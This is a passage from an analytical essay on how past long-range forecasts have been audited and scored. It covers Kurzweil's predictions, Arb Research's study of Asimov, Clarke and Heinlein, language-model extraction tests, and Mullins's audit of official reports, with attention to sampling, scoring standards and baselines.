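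IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that people would carry small devices, this had arguably already happened, since many in his audience may have been carrying smartphones or pocket computers. Luu likewise found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as that the world economy would not collapse. A bold forecaster deserves some patience if his bold predictions sometimes come true, but getting dull ones right is little evidence that he can get bold ones right.

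### Luu's list of 59 predictions

Luu was responding to Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis repeated the 86 percent figure but described the 147 predictions as the ones Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, when they were only one book's predictions for 2009. He also cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which was a different set. Luu found an archived copy of that list from the time of Diamandis's article and graded the predictions in it.

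Luu's 7 percent therefore comes from a different set of predictions than the 147. Only about 15 items on the Wikipedia list were for 2009, and about 40 were for 2019. The list left out some failures, such as a prediction that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. It also left out a success, Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000.

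Kurzweil and Luu also graded predictions differently. Kurzweil marked "cables are disappearing" as correct for 2009 because wireless devices were spreading. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. Kurzweil also marked computer displays built into eyeglasses as correct, partly because some soldiers used them. Luu refused credit because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, when the book came out.

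Luu left out predictions that he thought were undefined or that he couldn't judge. One was that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second, which he called technically true, though he considered the measure almost meaningless. Including three more predictions that are arguably correct would raise Kurzweil's score to 7 of 62, or 11 percent.

### Armstrong's random draw and volunteer ratings

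Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, started with a small random sample in 2012. He numbered the 63 paragraphs of predictions in the book's chapter on 2009, drew ten and graded them himself. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that five were true to some extent, four were false to some extent, and he could not classify one.

A sample of ten has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, but this one was still large enough to cast doubt on Kurzweil's claim. If 86 percent of the paragraphs had been correct by Armstrong's standards, he would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding five or fewer correct ones among the ten.

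Armstrong then recruited volunteers and split the same chapter into 172 statements. According to his account of the methods, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people offered to help and 9 did so, making 531 ratings. Each worked through the statements in a separate random order and marked them true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Armstrong told them to accept anything that had come true by the end of 2011, to ignore how obvious a prediction was, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when he was ambiguous.

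These volunteers rated 42 percent of the statements they saw as true or weakly true and 46 percent as false or weakly false. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points, judged the same statements except one, with almost the same instructions. They were much harsher, rating 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. The only important differences were who the raters were and how freely they could choose which statements to rate. Since the Youtopia group covered all 171 statements, their choices could not have distorted the result much. Most of the 12-point difference probably came from who did the rating, but some of it may be chance because the first group gave only about three ratings per statement.

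Graders also had to decide what counts as one prediction. Armstrong found 63 paragraphs and then 172 statements in the same chapter, while Kurzweil has reported totals of both 108 and 147. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is one miss and one easy hit if counted as two predictions, but a miss if counted as one. Suppose a forecaster gets half of her individual claims right and the claims are independent. If an auditor groups them in threes and requires all three to be correct, her hit rate falls to about 13 percent.

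In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked raters to ignore the effects of Covid-19. Otherwise Kurzweil might have received credit for predicting remote teaching that was due to the pandemic. This time there was no two-year grace period.

The response was much larger, with 34 people making 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. True and weakly true ratings together made up 24 percent, compared with 42 percent for the 2009 predictions. Forecasting 20 years ahead is probably harder than forecasting 10, but the stricter deadline and different raters may also have contributed to the drop.

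### Did 12 percent of the predictions come true, or 3?

Luu objects that Karnofsky treated the 12 percent as the share of predictions that came true, when it is the share of all *votes* that were "true."

Suppose ten people rate ten predictions, and 10 of the 100 votes are "true." The pooled figure is 10 percent whether all ten people voted "true" on the same prediction or each prediction got only one "true" vote.

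Luu instead looked at each prediction's average rating on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Only 3 of the 105 predictions (about 3 percent) had an average that rounded to 1. The prediction rated closest to true, with an average of 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

He is right that 12 percent is not the share of predictions that came true, but the 3 percent figure is based on a very strict standard. If eight people rate a prediction as true and two rate it as false, its average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true." Averaging also reduces the number of clear failures. Only 32 of the 105 predictions, or 30 percent, had an average of 4.5 or higher, although about half of all votes were "false."

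A more natural standard might be whether most raters thought a prediction was true. At least 3 of the 105 predictions (about 3 percent) pass, because their averages were below 1.5, which requires a majority of "true" votes. If every prediction received about the same number of votes, no more than about 24 percent could pass, because only 12 percent of all votes were "true" and each passing prediction needs a majority. Finding the exact share would require the individual ratings.

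Luu also objects that raters skipped arbitrary questions, which gives some predictions more weight than others in a pooled figure. This problem seems less serious. Of the 34 raters in 2020, 24 rated everything and only four left gaps instead of working down the list. Armstrong found that excluding those four made almost no difference. The 2013 volunteers skipped far more, but they followed random orders, so the gaps should not have favored any particular kind of prediction.

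Luu's doubts about the raters themselves are harder to dismiss. Armstrong recruited heavily from readers of Less Wrong, an online forum where Luu thinks obviously wrong comments often get the most votes. The bias could go either way. Some readers told Armstrong that his volunteers might not know about the latest technology and so would mark correct predictions as false.

### How much comes from sampling and how much from scoring

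| Who scored | Predictions included | Standard | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009, from one book | Generous readings, a few years' delay allowed | 86% |
| Armstrong | 10 drawn at random from the same chapter | Partly true counts, true by 2011 | 50% |
| Armstrong's 9 volunteers | 172 statements from the same chapter | Same | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of those statements | Same | 30% |
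| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019, same book | Partly true counts, true in 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia, mostly for 2019 | Every part true as written | 7% |

The volunteers' percentages include undecided votes in the total. Leaving those out would raise the 42 percent to about 48, for example.

The highest and lowest scores differ by 79 points. Kurzweil, Armstrong's first volunteers and the Youtopia group all tried to cover the whole chapter on 2009, so sampling can't explain much of the difference between their results. Scoring, which here includes deciding what counts as one prediction, therefore accounts for at least 44 of the 79 points, or 56 if we use the Youtopia figure.

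The rest is much harder to divide among causes, because Luu used different predictions, a different grader and a stricter standard. The choice of predictions could matter a lot, since Armstrong's volunteers scored Kurzweil 18 points lower for 2019 than for 2009. But strictness alone could also explain the rest of the difference. One reader regraded the ten predictions in Armstrong's random sample, requiring every part to be basically right, and put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20 percent instead of 50. For 2019, a single set of ratings gives 24 percent when partly true votes count and 3 percent under Luu's rounding.

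A biased list can't plausibly explain the whole difference. Wikipedia's editors would have had to include misses at almost 90 times the rate of hits to turn a true hit rate of 86 percent into 7 percent by selection alone. Diamandis cited the list in Kurzweil's favor, so he evidently didn't think they had.

To separate the two effects, an auditor could have the same raters grade both the Wikipedia list and the 172 statements, each by both Luu's standard and Armstrong's. The raters should not know whose predictions they are grading. One reader of Armstrong's work suggested showing some raters reversed versions, such as "Technology X will *not* be ubiquitous." If the share of raters who agreed with a prediction and the share who agreed with its reversed version added up to more than 100 percent, the auditor would know that the raters were too ready to agree.

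## Extracting every prediction from three science-fiction writers

Kurzweil's graders worked through chapters of a single book. In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, looked for every technology-related prediction in all the nonfiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein that it could find in digital form. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance report*, gives Arb's verdict that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

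Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the study. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and people often replied that nobody can say anything useful about the long-run future. He wanted to know whether past long-range forecasts had been as poor as that reply implied.

### Choosing the "Big Three"

Karnofsky was looking for people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, who had probably been thoughtful about it, and who were not famous for having been right. He vaguely remembered that science fiction has a "Big Three," googled it, and took the names that came up. He also searched briefly to see whether their predictions were relevant, and found a couple of articles with a few good and bad examples. He says he hasn't done the same with anyone else and discarded the results.

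The preliminary search is a small weakness, because if he had found only embarrassing predictions, he might have looked for other authors, perhaps without noticing why. He could have avoided this by writing down the three names before searching.

His main defense of choosing these three writers is that they are famous for entertaining fiction, while Arb scored only their nonfiction. But Clarke and Asimov are also known partly for their predictions. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credited Clarke with foreseeing the iPad in 1968 and Asimov with foreseeing online education. A talk in NASA's archive, *Arthur C. Clarke*, is subtitled "Prophet of the Space Age."

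A reputation for foresight would bias the choice of authors only if it helped to make them famous. One reader of Karnofsky's post thought it might have, since a writer whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous would struggle to become a classic. Heinlein fits this theory poorly. In his 1947 novel *Rocket Ship Galileo*, according to SF Encyclopedia, teenage boys build most of a spaceship in a backyard, but he still became one of the Big Three. Asimov denied having any gift for prophecy, according to Big Issue. He described a story in which he had predicted that nobody would climb Everest. The story came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit.

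It seems more likely that the three writers became famous first and that journalists then looked for predictions they had gotten right. If so, choosing these three did little to favor accurate authors. It could still have favored their more accurate writing, because an essay that looks prescient is more likely to end up online.

### The third of the writing that Arb could find

Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, covering about 33 percent of the three authors' nonfiction. It used pattern-matching software and manual reading to pull out the predictions, then worked with contractors to score them. The project took about eight weeks.

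Karnofsky's tables cover 458 predictions made at least 30 years ahead, of which Arb judged 171 clearly right, or 37 percent. If the missing two thirds contain predictions at the same rate, there are about 930 more. The hit rate for everything the three wrote could then be anywhere from 12 percent, if all the missing predictions failed, to 79 percent, if they all came true.

A moderate bias is plausible, though neither extreme is. By Meng's identity, a correlation of 0.1 between a prediction being available and being correct would raise the measured hit rate by about 7 percentage points. Asimov's 1964 predictions about 2014 are a likely source of such a correlation. Karnofsky draws his examples of Asimov at his best from them, and they were well known enough for Scientific American to review them separately. The predictions in Asimov's forgotten articles may be less accurate.

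Only a much stronger bias could turn a terrible record into this one. If the true hit rate were 10 percent, like the one Luu gave Dixon, correct predictions would have to be more than five times as likely as the rest to enter Arb's collection. Arb could check for such a bias by scoring a small random sample of the missing writing.

Even an incomplete collection of predictions prevents some mistakes. Karnofsky was impressed that Heinlein expected people to still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he saw another source in which Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay. Someone who had read only the first source would have credited Heinlein with a realistic forecast.

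### Hit rates with and without near misses

Arb scored each prediction as "unambiguously right," "unambiguously wrong," or "ambiguous or near miss." Karnofsky excluded the last group from his hit rates. The final column below includes it in the denominator.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without these | Hit rate with these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
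| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Asimov's hit rate falls the most because more than a fifth of his predictions were in the middle group. Luu objects to leaving out near misses, since "a near miss is still a miss," but he would leave out predictions that are truly ambiguous. Arb put both kinds in one category, so we can't calculate the hit rate by Luu's rule without going through the predictions again. For Asimov, it would be between 35 and 44 percent.

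Either way, Karnofsky's statement that Asimov got "about half" right is generous.

Asimov was much better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture. He got 11 predictions right and 4 wrong on capabilities, and 12 right and 25 wrong on economic and cultural effects. Including the 8 ambiguous cases or near misses on capabilities in the denominator lowers that hit rate from 73 percent to 48 percent.

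### Were the difficult predictions really difficult?

Arb had no baseline, so the scorers rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something "prescient" with no trend to go on. Karnofsky counts a 4 or a 5 as difficult. These are the shares that came true, with near misses in the denominator:

| | Difficult predictions | All other predictions |
|---|---|---|
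| Asimov | 10 of 28 (36%) | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| Clarke | 14 of 28 (50%) | 115 of 297 (39%) |
| Heinlein | 1 of 18 (6%) | 18 of 49 (37%) |

The three writers did about equally well on the easier predictions. Heinlein looks bad because nearly all his difficult predictions failed, and many of those were outlandish claims about space travel.

Surprisingly, Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions came true at least as often as their easy ones. The numbers are small, so this may be chance. But the scorers were also guessing in 2022 how difficult each prediction would have seemed decades earlier, and they knew what had happened since. It is easier to call a prediction prescient if it came true, and a wild prediction that failed can look silly rather than difficult. If hindsight swayed the scorers even occasionally, the difficult category would contain too many hits.

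Karnofsky also reports results for the difficult predictions that were purely about technology and had a definite date. Asimov had 5 right and 1 wrong, or 83 percent. One of the correct ones was that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, with a manned expedition in the works. A forecaster who is right half the time would do at least this well about one time in nine. Asimov also had four ambiguous cases or near misses, which reduce the figure to 50 percent if they are included in the total. Clarke had 6 right, 5 wrong and 2 in between, and Heinlein had none right, 1 wrong and 1 in between.

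Subsets this small can change when a scorer revises a rating. Karnofsky had picked Clarke's 1964 prediction of instant worldwide communication as an example from the strictest group. Arb then lowered its difficulty score to 3, which removed it from the group. Karnofsky disagreed and thought the prediction was more impressive than any that still qualified with a 4.

### What counts as a prediction by Clarke

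Clarke made 325 of the 458 predictions, so the combined hit rate mostly reflects his record. Dozens of the entries for him in Arb's spreadsheet come from one 1986 book, *July 20, 2019: Life in the 21st Century*.

One sentence in that book lists jobs that the descendants of factory robots would do by 2019. Arb split it into at least five predictions. It marked undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors as right, and "cybernetic companions" as wrong. Clarke gets four hits and a miss from a sentence that would count as one miss if every part had to be correct.

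Parts of the book describe imaginary scenes, although Arb was supposed to exclude fiction. For example, a character called Halley Archer starts "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, at age 92. Arb scored this as a failed prediction, which seems harsh if Clarke was only illustrating a possibility.

Most of the three authors' predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. In a book that Arb dates to 1960, Clarke wrote that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate a world away from their patients. Arb gave this a deadline of 1997 and marked it wrong, commenting that remote surgery is "rare and dodgy." Big Issue cites a version of the idea from a 1964 television interview, involving brain surgeons in Edinburgh, as an example of almost uncanny vision. Because Clarke gave no date, it is hard to call either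 judgment wrong.

The same method helped him with 3D printing. He had written that we "may one day" have machines that build solid objects from the atoms up, and Arb marked this prediction correct, again with a deadline of 1997. Luu, who skipped Kaku's "may" statements, would not have counted it.

### What three writers can show about futurists

If Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were a random sample of mid-century writers who thought about technology, their hit rates of 35, 40 and 28 percent would put the average for all such writers between about 20 and 48 percent. Scoring another thousand predictions by these three would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three writers.

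The three writers were neither a random sample nor independent. *Arthur C. Clarke* mentions that they all knew each other and that Clarke corresponded regularly with the other two for decades. People who exchange ideas for that long may make the same mistakes. Clarke predicted in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and Heinlein was at least as optimistic about space. Three authors from another circle might have been too optimistic about something else, or less optimistic in general.

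Karnofsky treats the three writers as a guide to what we can expect from people who are "not professional, specialized or notably lucky forecasters" but make a reasonably thoughtful attempt at prediction. Heinlein perhaps fits that description. Clarke was an engineer and scientist who wrote whole books about the future, so he seems closer to a specialist, at least on rockets. Although the study is good evidence about these three writers, it is weak evidence about futurists in general.

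### Karnofsky's case and Luu's reply

Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine," though he doesn't claim that the three were reliable. He found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke pretty solid and Heinlein unserious, and says one could call the group mediocre but not clueless. They were predicting at least 30 years ahead, often more than 50, and many of their correct predictions did not seem obvious. He says he has no quantitative benchmark for "fine" and invites readers to judge the predictions for themselves.

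He then argues that today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than the science-fiction writers' predictions. The writers gave no probabilities and little reasoning, whereas his colleagues spent thousands of hours on reports, weighed counterarguments and practiced giving realistic probabilities. Even if AI forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, which were right about half the time on hard questions, he thinks that is enough reason to take the possibility of a "most important century" seriously.

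Luu thinks Arb was too generous about near misses and also scored as right several statements that he would not count as predictions. One is a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sports too predictable to be interesting. Another says that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. A third says that the effects of pollution will become more apparent and efforts to deal with it more strenuous, which mostly means that an existing trend will continue.

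Arb acknowledges that the predictions are usually very vague, and that almost none specify a measurable threshold that a technology will pass by a particular year. Luu therefore rightly objects to using their hit rate to support precise forecasts about AI. Predicting correctly that computers will become important in medicine is much easier than predicting the year they will outperform doctors, so a 40 percent hit rate on the first kind of claim does not show how accurate the second kind will be.

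Luu concedes, though, that the three still score significantly higher than his own futurists once their near misses count against them. Their lead would probably survive his other complaint too. Even if he counted half of the 171 predictions that Arb scored as right as wrong, the combined hit rate would still be 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for Dixon. Some of that lead may come from vagueness, since Luu refused to score the vaguest people on Wikipedia's list.

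On AI, Luu doubts that the extra effort helps if the crucial number is a guess. One report that Karnofsky relies on puts the chance of AI powerful enough to transform society anywhere from 34 to 88 percent, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. Luu complains that its authors had no deep expertise in computer hardware and made up their figure for the fall in price. He also thinks Karnofsky's errors all favor the conclusion Karnofsky prefers.

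Arb's study can't show whether effort helps, because all three writers made casual predictions. Finding out would require scoring careful long-range forecasts from the same period in the same way. Karnofsky's more modest claim, that there is evidence against the view that *nobody* can foresee anything interesting 50 years ahead, is better supported. In 1964, for example, Asimov expected people to read documents and passages from books on a phone screen. But with this many predictions, a few striking hits might also come from luck.

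### Five dollars per correction

Arb published its data and offered readers $5 for every cell it changed because of their criticism. Luu, who distrusted the volunteers who rated Kurzweil's predictions, thinks these steps and Arb's own review of the scores are a reasonable way to deal with unreliable raters.

Some corrections on the forum Less Wrong show how much the scores depend on context. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb scored this as right, apparently because of autopilots. A reader pointed out that Heinlein meant central control, and Arb's data collector agreed to change the score to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was a complete miss.

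The same reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than 50 years. Sputnik went up eight years later, but the data collector replied that in the original passage a couple are discussing a visit to an elderly aunt on the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. Another reader wondered why Asimov had predicted in 1990 that there would be permanent cities in space within ten years. Asimov had not given that deadline. The only date in that section was the year 3000, so Arb moved the prediction to its list of unresolved ones.

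Single corrections like these have little effect. Moving one of Heinlein's 19 hits to the ambiguous category lowers his hit rate by about 1.5 points. The remaining errors would matter more if most of them favored one side, but a bounty is a poor way to check this because readers look for mistakes where a score surprises them. A second team could learn more by scoring 50 randomly chosen predictions without seeing Arb's scores.

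### Extraction by language models

Covering just three writers took eight weeks of work, so Jonny Spicer tested whether language models could do some of it and described the test in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. In early 2025 he gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov from Arb's collection and asked them to extract its technology predictions and score them on Arb's scale.

In a run that he considered representative, the model listed 15 predictions, and Arb's human readers had found 14. The model found 10 of Arb's 14 and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb did, so it found and agreed on half of the human predictions. All 15 of the model's predictions matched an entry in Arb's set, with several sometimes matching the same one.

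The model missed four predictions. Two were about fertility, and Spicer suspects that the model did not classify them as related to technology. The other two predicted a space station and a return to the Moon "in force," and the model may have merged them with other predictions about space. Four cases are too few to show whether the model tends to miss right predictions more often than wrong ones.

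The number of predictions also varied when Spicer repeated the test on the same text. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 per run, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. The newer o1 model varied less, finding between 12 and 17. A pre-registered plan should therefore specify how many runs to do and how to combine them.

The model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's, so Spicer adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the two closer. The agreement on 7 out of 10 may therefore overstate how closely the model would match Arb on other articles, for the same reason that winners' scores fall on new questions. To check, he would need to try the final instructions on an article he had not used while adjusting them. Even then, agreement with Arb would not mean the scores were right, since Luu might well prefer the harsher ones.

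Automation would also leave auditors with the slowest part of the job, collecting the texts. This took five of Arb's eight person-weeks, and Spicer did not try to automate it. If extraction and scoring come to take almost no work, auditors will be tempted to choose authors whose work is already online, and so leave out the forgotten writing that is most important to include in a good audit.

A much larger automated audit followed in December 2025. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes that he was reading ten-year-old threads on Hacker News, a technology forum, and mentally grading the comments for foresight when he realized that a language model might do it better. For *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025), he had ChatGPT 5.1 grade the discussions of all 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015, which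 took 930 calls to the model and cost about $60.

He chose threads that reached the front page in 2015, before anyone knew which comments would turn out to be right, which is better than choosing from memory. His website then ranks commenters by average grade in a *Hall of Fame*, which selects on the outcome. The top commenter averaged an A− over 25 grades. One of that person's A+ grades was for being "clear-eyed" about the programming languages Go and Rust, which seems to reward good judgment about the technology of 2015 at least as much as foresight. Grading the same people's comments from another month would be an easy hold-out test. In the Hacker News thread about the project, a commenter suggested grading everyone's stock-market predictions and then checking what the most accurate user expected over the next six months. This would be a sensible way to test that user, but investing on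 those predictions would be risky.

Language models can also help with forecasts collected in advance. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used web-searching AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and to determine the answers several months later. Their company, FutureSearch, estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to distinguish a good forecaster from a great one. By that standard, Asimov's 66 predictions are far too few to show whether he was better than Clarke. The company also notes that Metaculus, a forecasting site, annuls about 8 percent of its questions for ambiguity or other problems, even though they are professionally edited. Any scorers are therefore bound to disagree about some of Clarke's and Heinlein's sentences, which the two writers never meant as forecasting questions.

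## Extracting every forecast from official and technical reports

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein mostly made predictions in passing, but government agencies, research institutes and professional futurists have written whole reports about what will probably happen, often with dates and figures. Several auditors have tried to score these reports in full.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge the whole list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 percent of the forecasts proved accurate.

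The experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it had not happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This threshold is strict, because a forecast rated 2 by seven experts and 3 by an eighth would average 2.125 and fail. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list alone and found that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25 percent had come close, so an auditor who accepted near misses could report 74 percent as accurate.

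Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as 5 to 1 in favor, or 83 percent, so they presumably thought everything on the main list was likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about half in each of the other eight fields. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because its rising performance and falling costs were already visible in 1967.

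### Why a complete list is still a sample of one book

Albright scored every item, so he could not have favored hits or misses within the list. *The Year 2000* also became famous long before anyone could check its forecasts, so its accuracy can't explain its fame. But his result covers only one book.

The 100 forecasts were not independent. If Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic about nuclear engineering, for example, they probably got several items wrong for the same reason.

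The mix of topics also affects the overall hit rate. Suppose 12 of the 15 forecasts about computing were right, along with 33 of the other 85, for an overall hit rate of 45 percent. If half of the 100 forecasts had been about computing, the same accuracy in each group would have produced a hit rate of about 59 percent.

To find out how much hit rates vary between books, an auditor has to score several of them in the same way.

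### Mullins's audit of long-range reports

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is the follow-up study that Muehlhauser commissioned for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for their analytical rigor and relevance to its work. They included United Nations population projections, two NASA reports, the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and *The Year 2000*. Mullins dropped one, the Brundtland Commission's report on sustainable development, because it cited other people's forecasts instead of making its own.

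Her team extracted 769 forecasts from the remaining 16 documents and found 761 of them clear enough to assess. The researchers could verify 435, and Mullins removed 12 outliers before the statistical analysis, which left 423. Mullins writes that the team took as many forecasts as possible from each document, but researchers were also told to aim for a variety of subjects and time frames, so this was not quite full-corpus extraction.

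All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as a success if the event came no more than 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon early or late. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 therefore had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave a range of years, the event had to fall within it.

By this rule, 152 of the 435 verified forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. Demographic forecasts did best, at 41 percent, and economic ones worst, at 19 percent. But the differences between documents were larger. Among those with at least 25 verified forecasts, the hit rate ranged from 16 percent for a 1964 report from the RAND Corporation to 68 percent for NASA's *Outlook for Space*. An auditor who had read only one of these reports could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the overall hit rate. *The Year 2000* scored 12 out of 32, or 38 percent, close to the overall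 average.

This variation undermines one of Mullins's main findings, that forecasts from trend analysis are more accurate than forecasts from expert opinion. Nearly all of the 61 expert-opinion forecasts came from the RAND report, and all 37 of the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. The difference in accuracy may therefore reflect those two documents more than the methods.

Even a larger set of published reports would cover only part of the field. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) points out that much of what futurists write belongs to their clients and never becomes public.

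### The 326 forecasts that nobody verified

Mullins's team could not verify 326 of the 761 assessable forecasts (43 percent) because it lacked time or reliable information. The true hit rate could therefore be anywhere from 20 percent (152 of 761), if all the unverified forecasts failed, to 63 percent (478 of 761), if they all succeeded.

The unverified forecasts probably did somewhat worse than the verified ones, because an invention that arrived on time tends to leave news reports and sales figures, while it can be hard to prove that something never happened. If the unverified forecasts succeeded half as often as the verified ones, the overall hit rate would be about 27 percent. Forecasts left unverified because the researchers ran out of time are less worrying, as long as the researchers did not start with the easiest or most famous cases.

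Finding out whether 50 randomly chosen unverified forecasts came true would have narrowed the 43-point gap between the bounds to a margin of error about 11 points wide.

The 12 outliers are a smaller problem. Mullins removed them because the events happened more than 23 years before or after the predicted date, so all 12 were failures. Removing them is selection on the outcome, but it raises the hit rate only from 35 to 36 percent. In five of the 12 cases, the event had apparently happened before the forecast was made. A 1967 population forecast for the year 2000, for instance, had already come true in 1965. The researchers may have misread what some of these forecasters meant.

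### Pre-registration when the outcomes are already known

Unlike the organizers of a new forecasting tournament, someone planning an audit of old reports can look up the outcomes before registering a plan, and may already know many of them. Registration therefore can't show that the auditor chose the reports without regard to whether their forecasts came true.

An auditor who hasn't yet calculated any hit rates can still prevent some later adjustments by committing to a list of documents, extraction rules, a tolerance for late events, a treatment of outliers and a baseline. Otherwise it would be tempting to try tolerances of 20, 30 and 40 percent and report the most interesting result.

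The public registration for Mullins's study listed its source documents. Muehlhauser explains that the final list differed because one planned document did not fit the criteria, and because the team needed more documents to reach its target of at least 400 verified forecasts. Both reasons are sensible, but the team could count verified forecasts only after checking some, so it may have had an idea of the hit rate when it looked for more documents. A ranked list of reserve documents in the registration would have removed that concern.

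Muehlhauser chose the documents after a quick skim, looking mainly for authors who wanted to say which events were more likely. A well-informed person who skims a 1970s report about the year 2000 will almost certainly notice some hits and misses, and this could have influenced his selection, though he had no obvious reason to favor accurate or inaccurate reports. It would have been safer to give the criteria to someone who knew little about the period, or to take every report in a library catalog that met them.

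Mullins also changed her rule for outliers after seeing the data. She considered leaving out the longest 5 percent of forecasts, but found this would remove 24 percent of the expert-opinion forecasts, all of them failures. She chose a looser cutoff that removed none. The change was fair, and she disclosed it, but an auditor should make such decisions before seeing which forecasts failed.

### How often would a guess succeed?

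Mullins concluded that forecasts at every horizon were more accurate than an uninformed guess. To calculate how often a guess would succeed, she assumed that each event happens at some point within 59 years and is equally likely to happen in any of them. The 59 years are the longest forecast she allowed for, 36 years, plus the largest error she allowed, 23 years. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the period that counts as a success is 1 + 0.6*t* years long, so the chance of a lucky guess is

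(1 + 0.6t) / 59

This gives 12 percent for a forecast 10 years ahead and 35 percent for 33 years ahead. Mullins averaged over horizons from 1 to 36 years and got 21 percent, but her forecasts were all for at least 10 years ahead. Averaging from 10 to 36 years gives 25 percent.

Comparing each group of forecasts with guesses over the same horizon is more informative. The last column assumes that the forecasts in each group were spread evenly over that group's years.

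| Horizon | Successes | Hit rate | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 31% |

The hit rate stays almost level across horizons, so Mullins found no horizon more accurate than another. But longer forecasts were judged more leniently, because a 33-year forecast could be almost 10 years early or late and still count as a success. By her own formula, the forecasters beat guessing by 22 percentage points at 10 years but by only about 5 beyond 20 years.

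Mullins's claim that every method beat guessing is wrong. In her statistical test, she assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence against that. Finding none doesn't show that the method was better. Expert opinion scored 17 percent in this test, below the 21 percent for guessing, yet she counted it among the methods that did better.

An appendix repeats the test with the outliers included. Expert opinion then scores 15 percent, which is significantly worse (at the 5 percent level) than guessing. The appendix gives the guess rate as 21 percent, but its results fit a rate of about 25 percent, so whether experts did significantly worse than guessing seems to depend on which rate is used.

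### Why two similar audits disagreed

Mullins had also worked on an earlier audit with a similar method, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate than shorter-range ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the hit rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to 10 years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy article, quotes Fye and colleagues' conclusion that long-term forecasts have "a worse success rate than a random guess."

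Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference. Fye and colleagues studied only technology, but limiting Mullins's study to technology would make the two studies disagree a little more. Technology forecasts did slightly better than average in her study, with 47 successes out of 128, or 37 percent.

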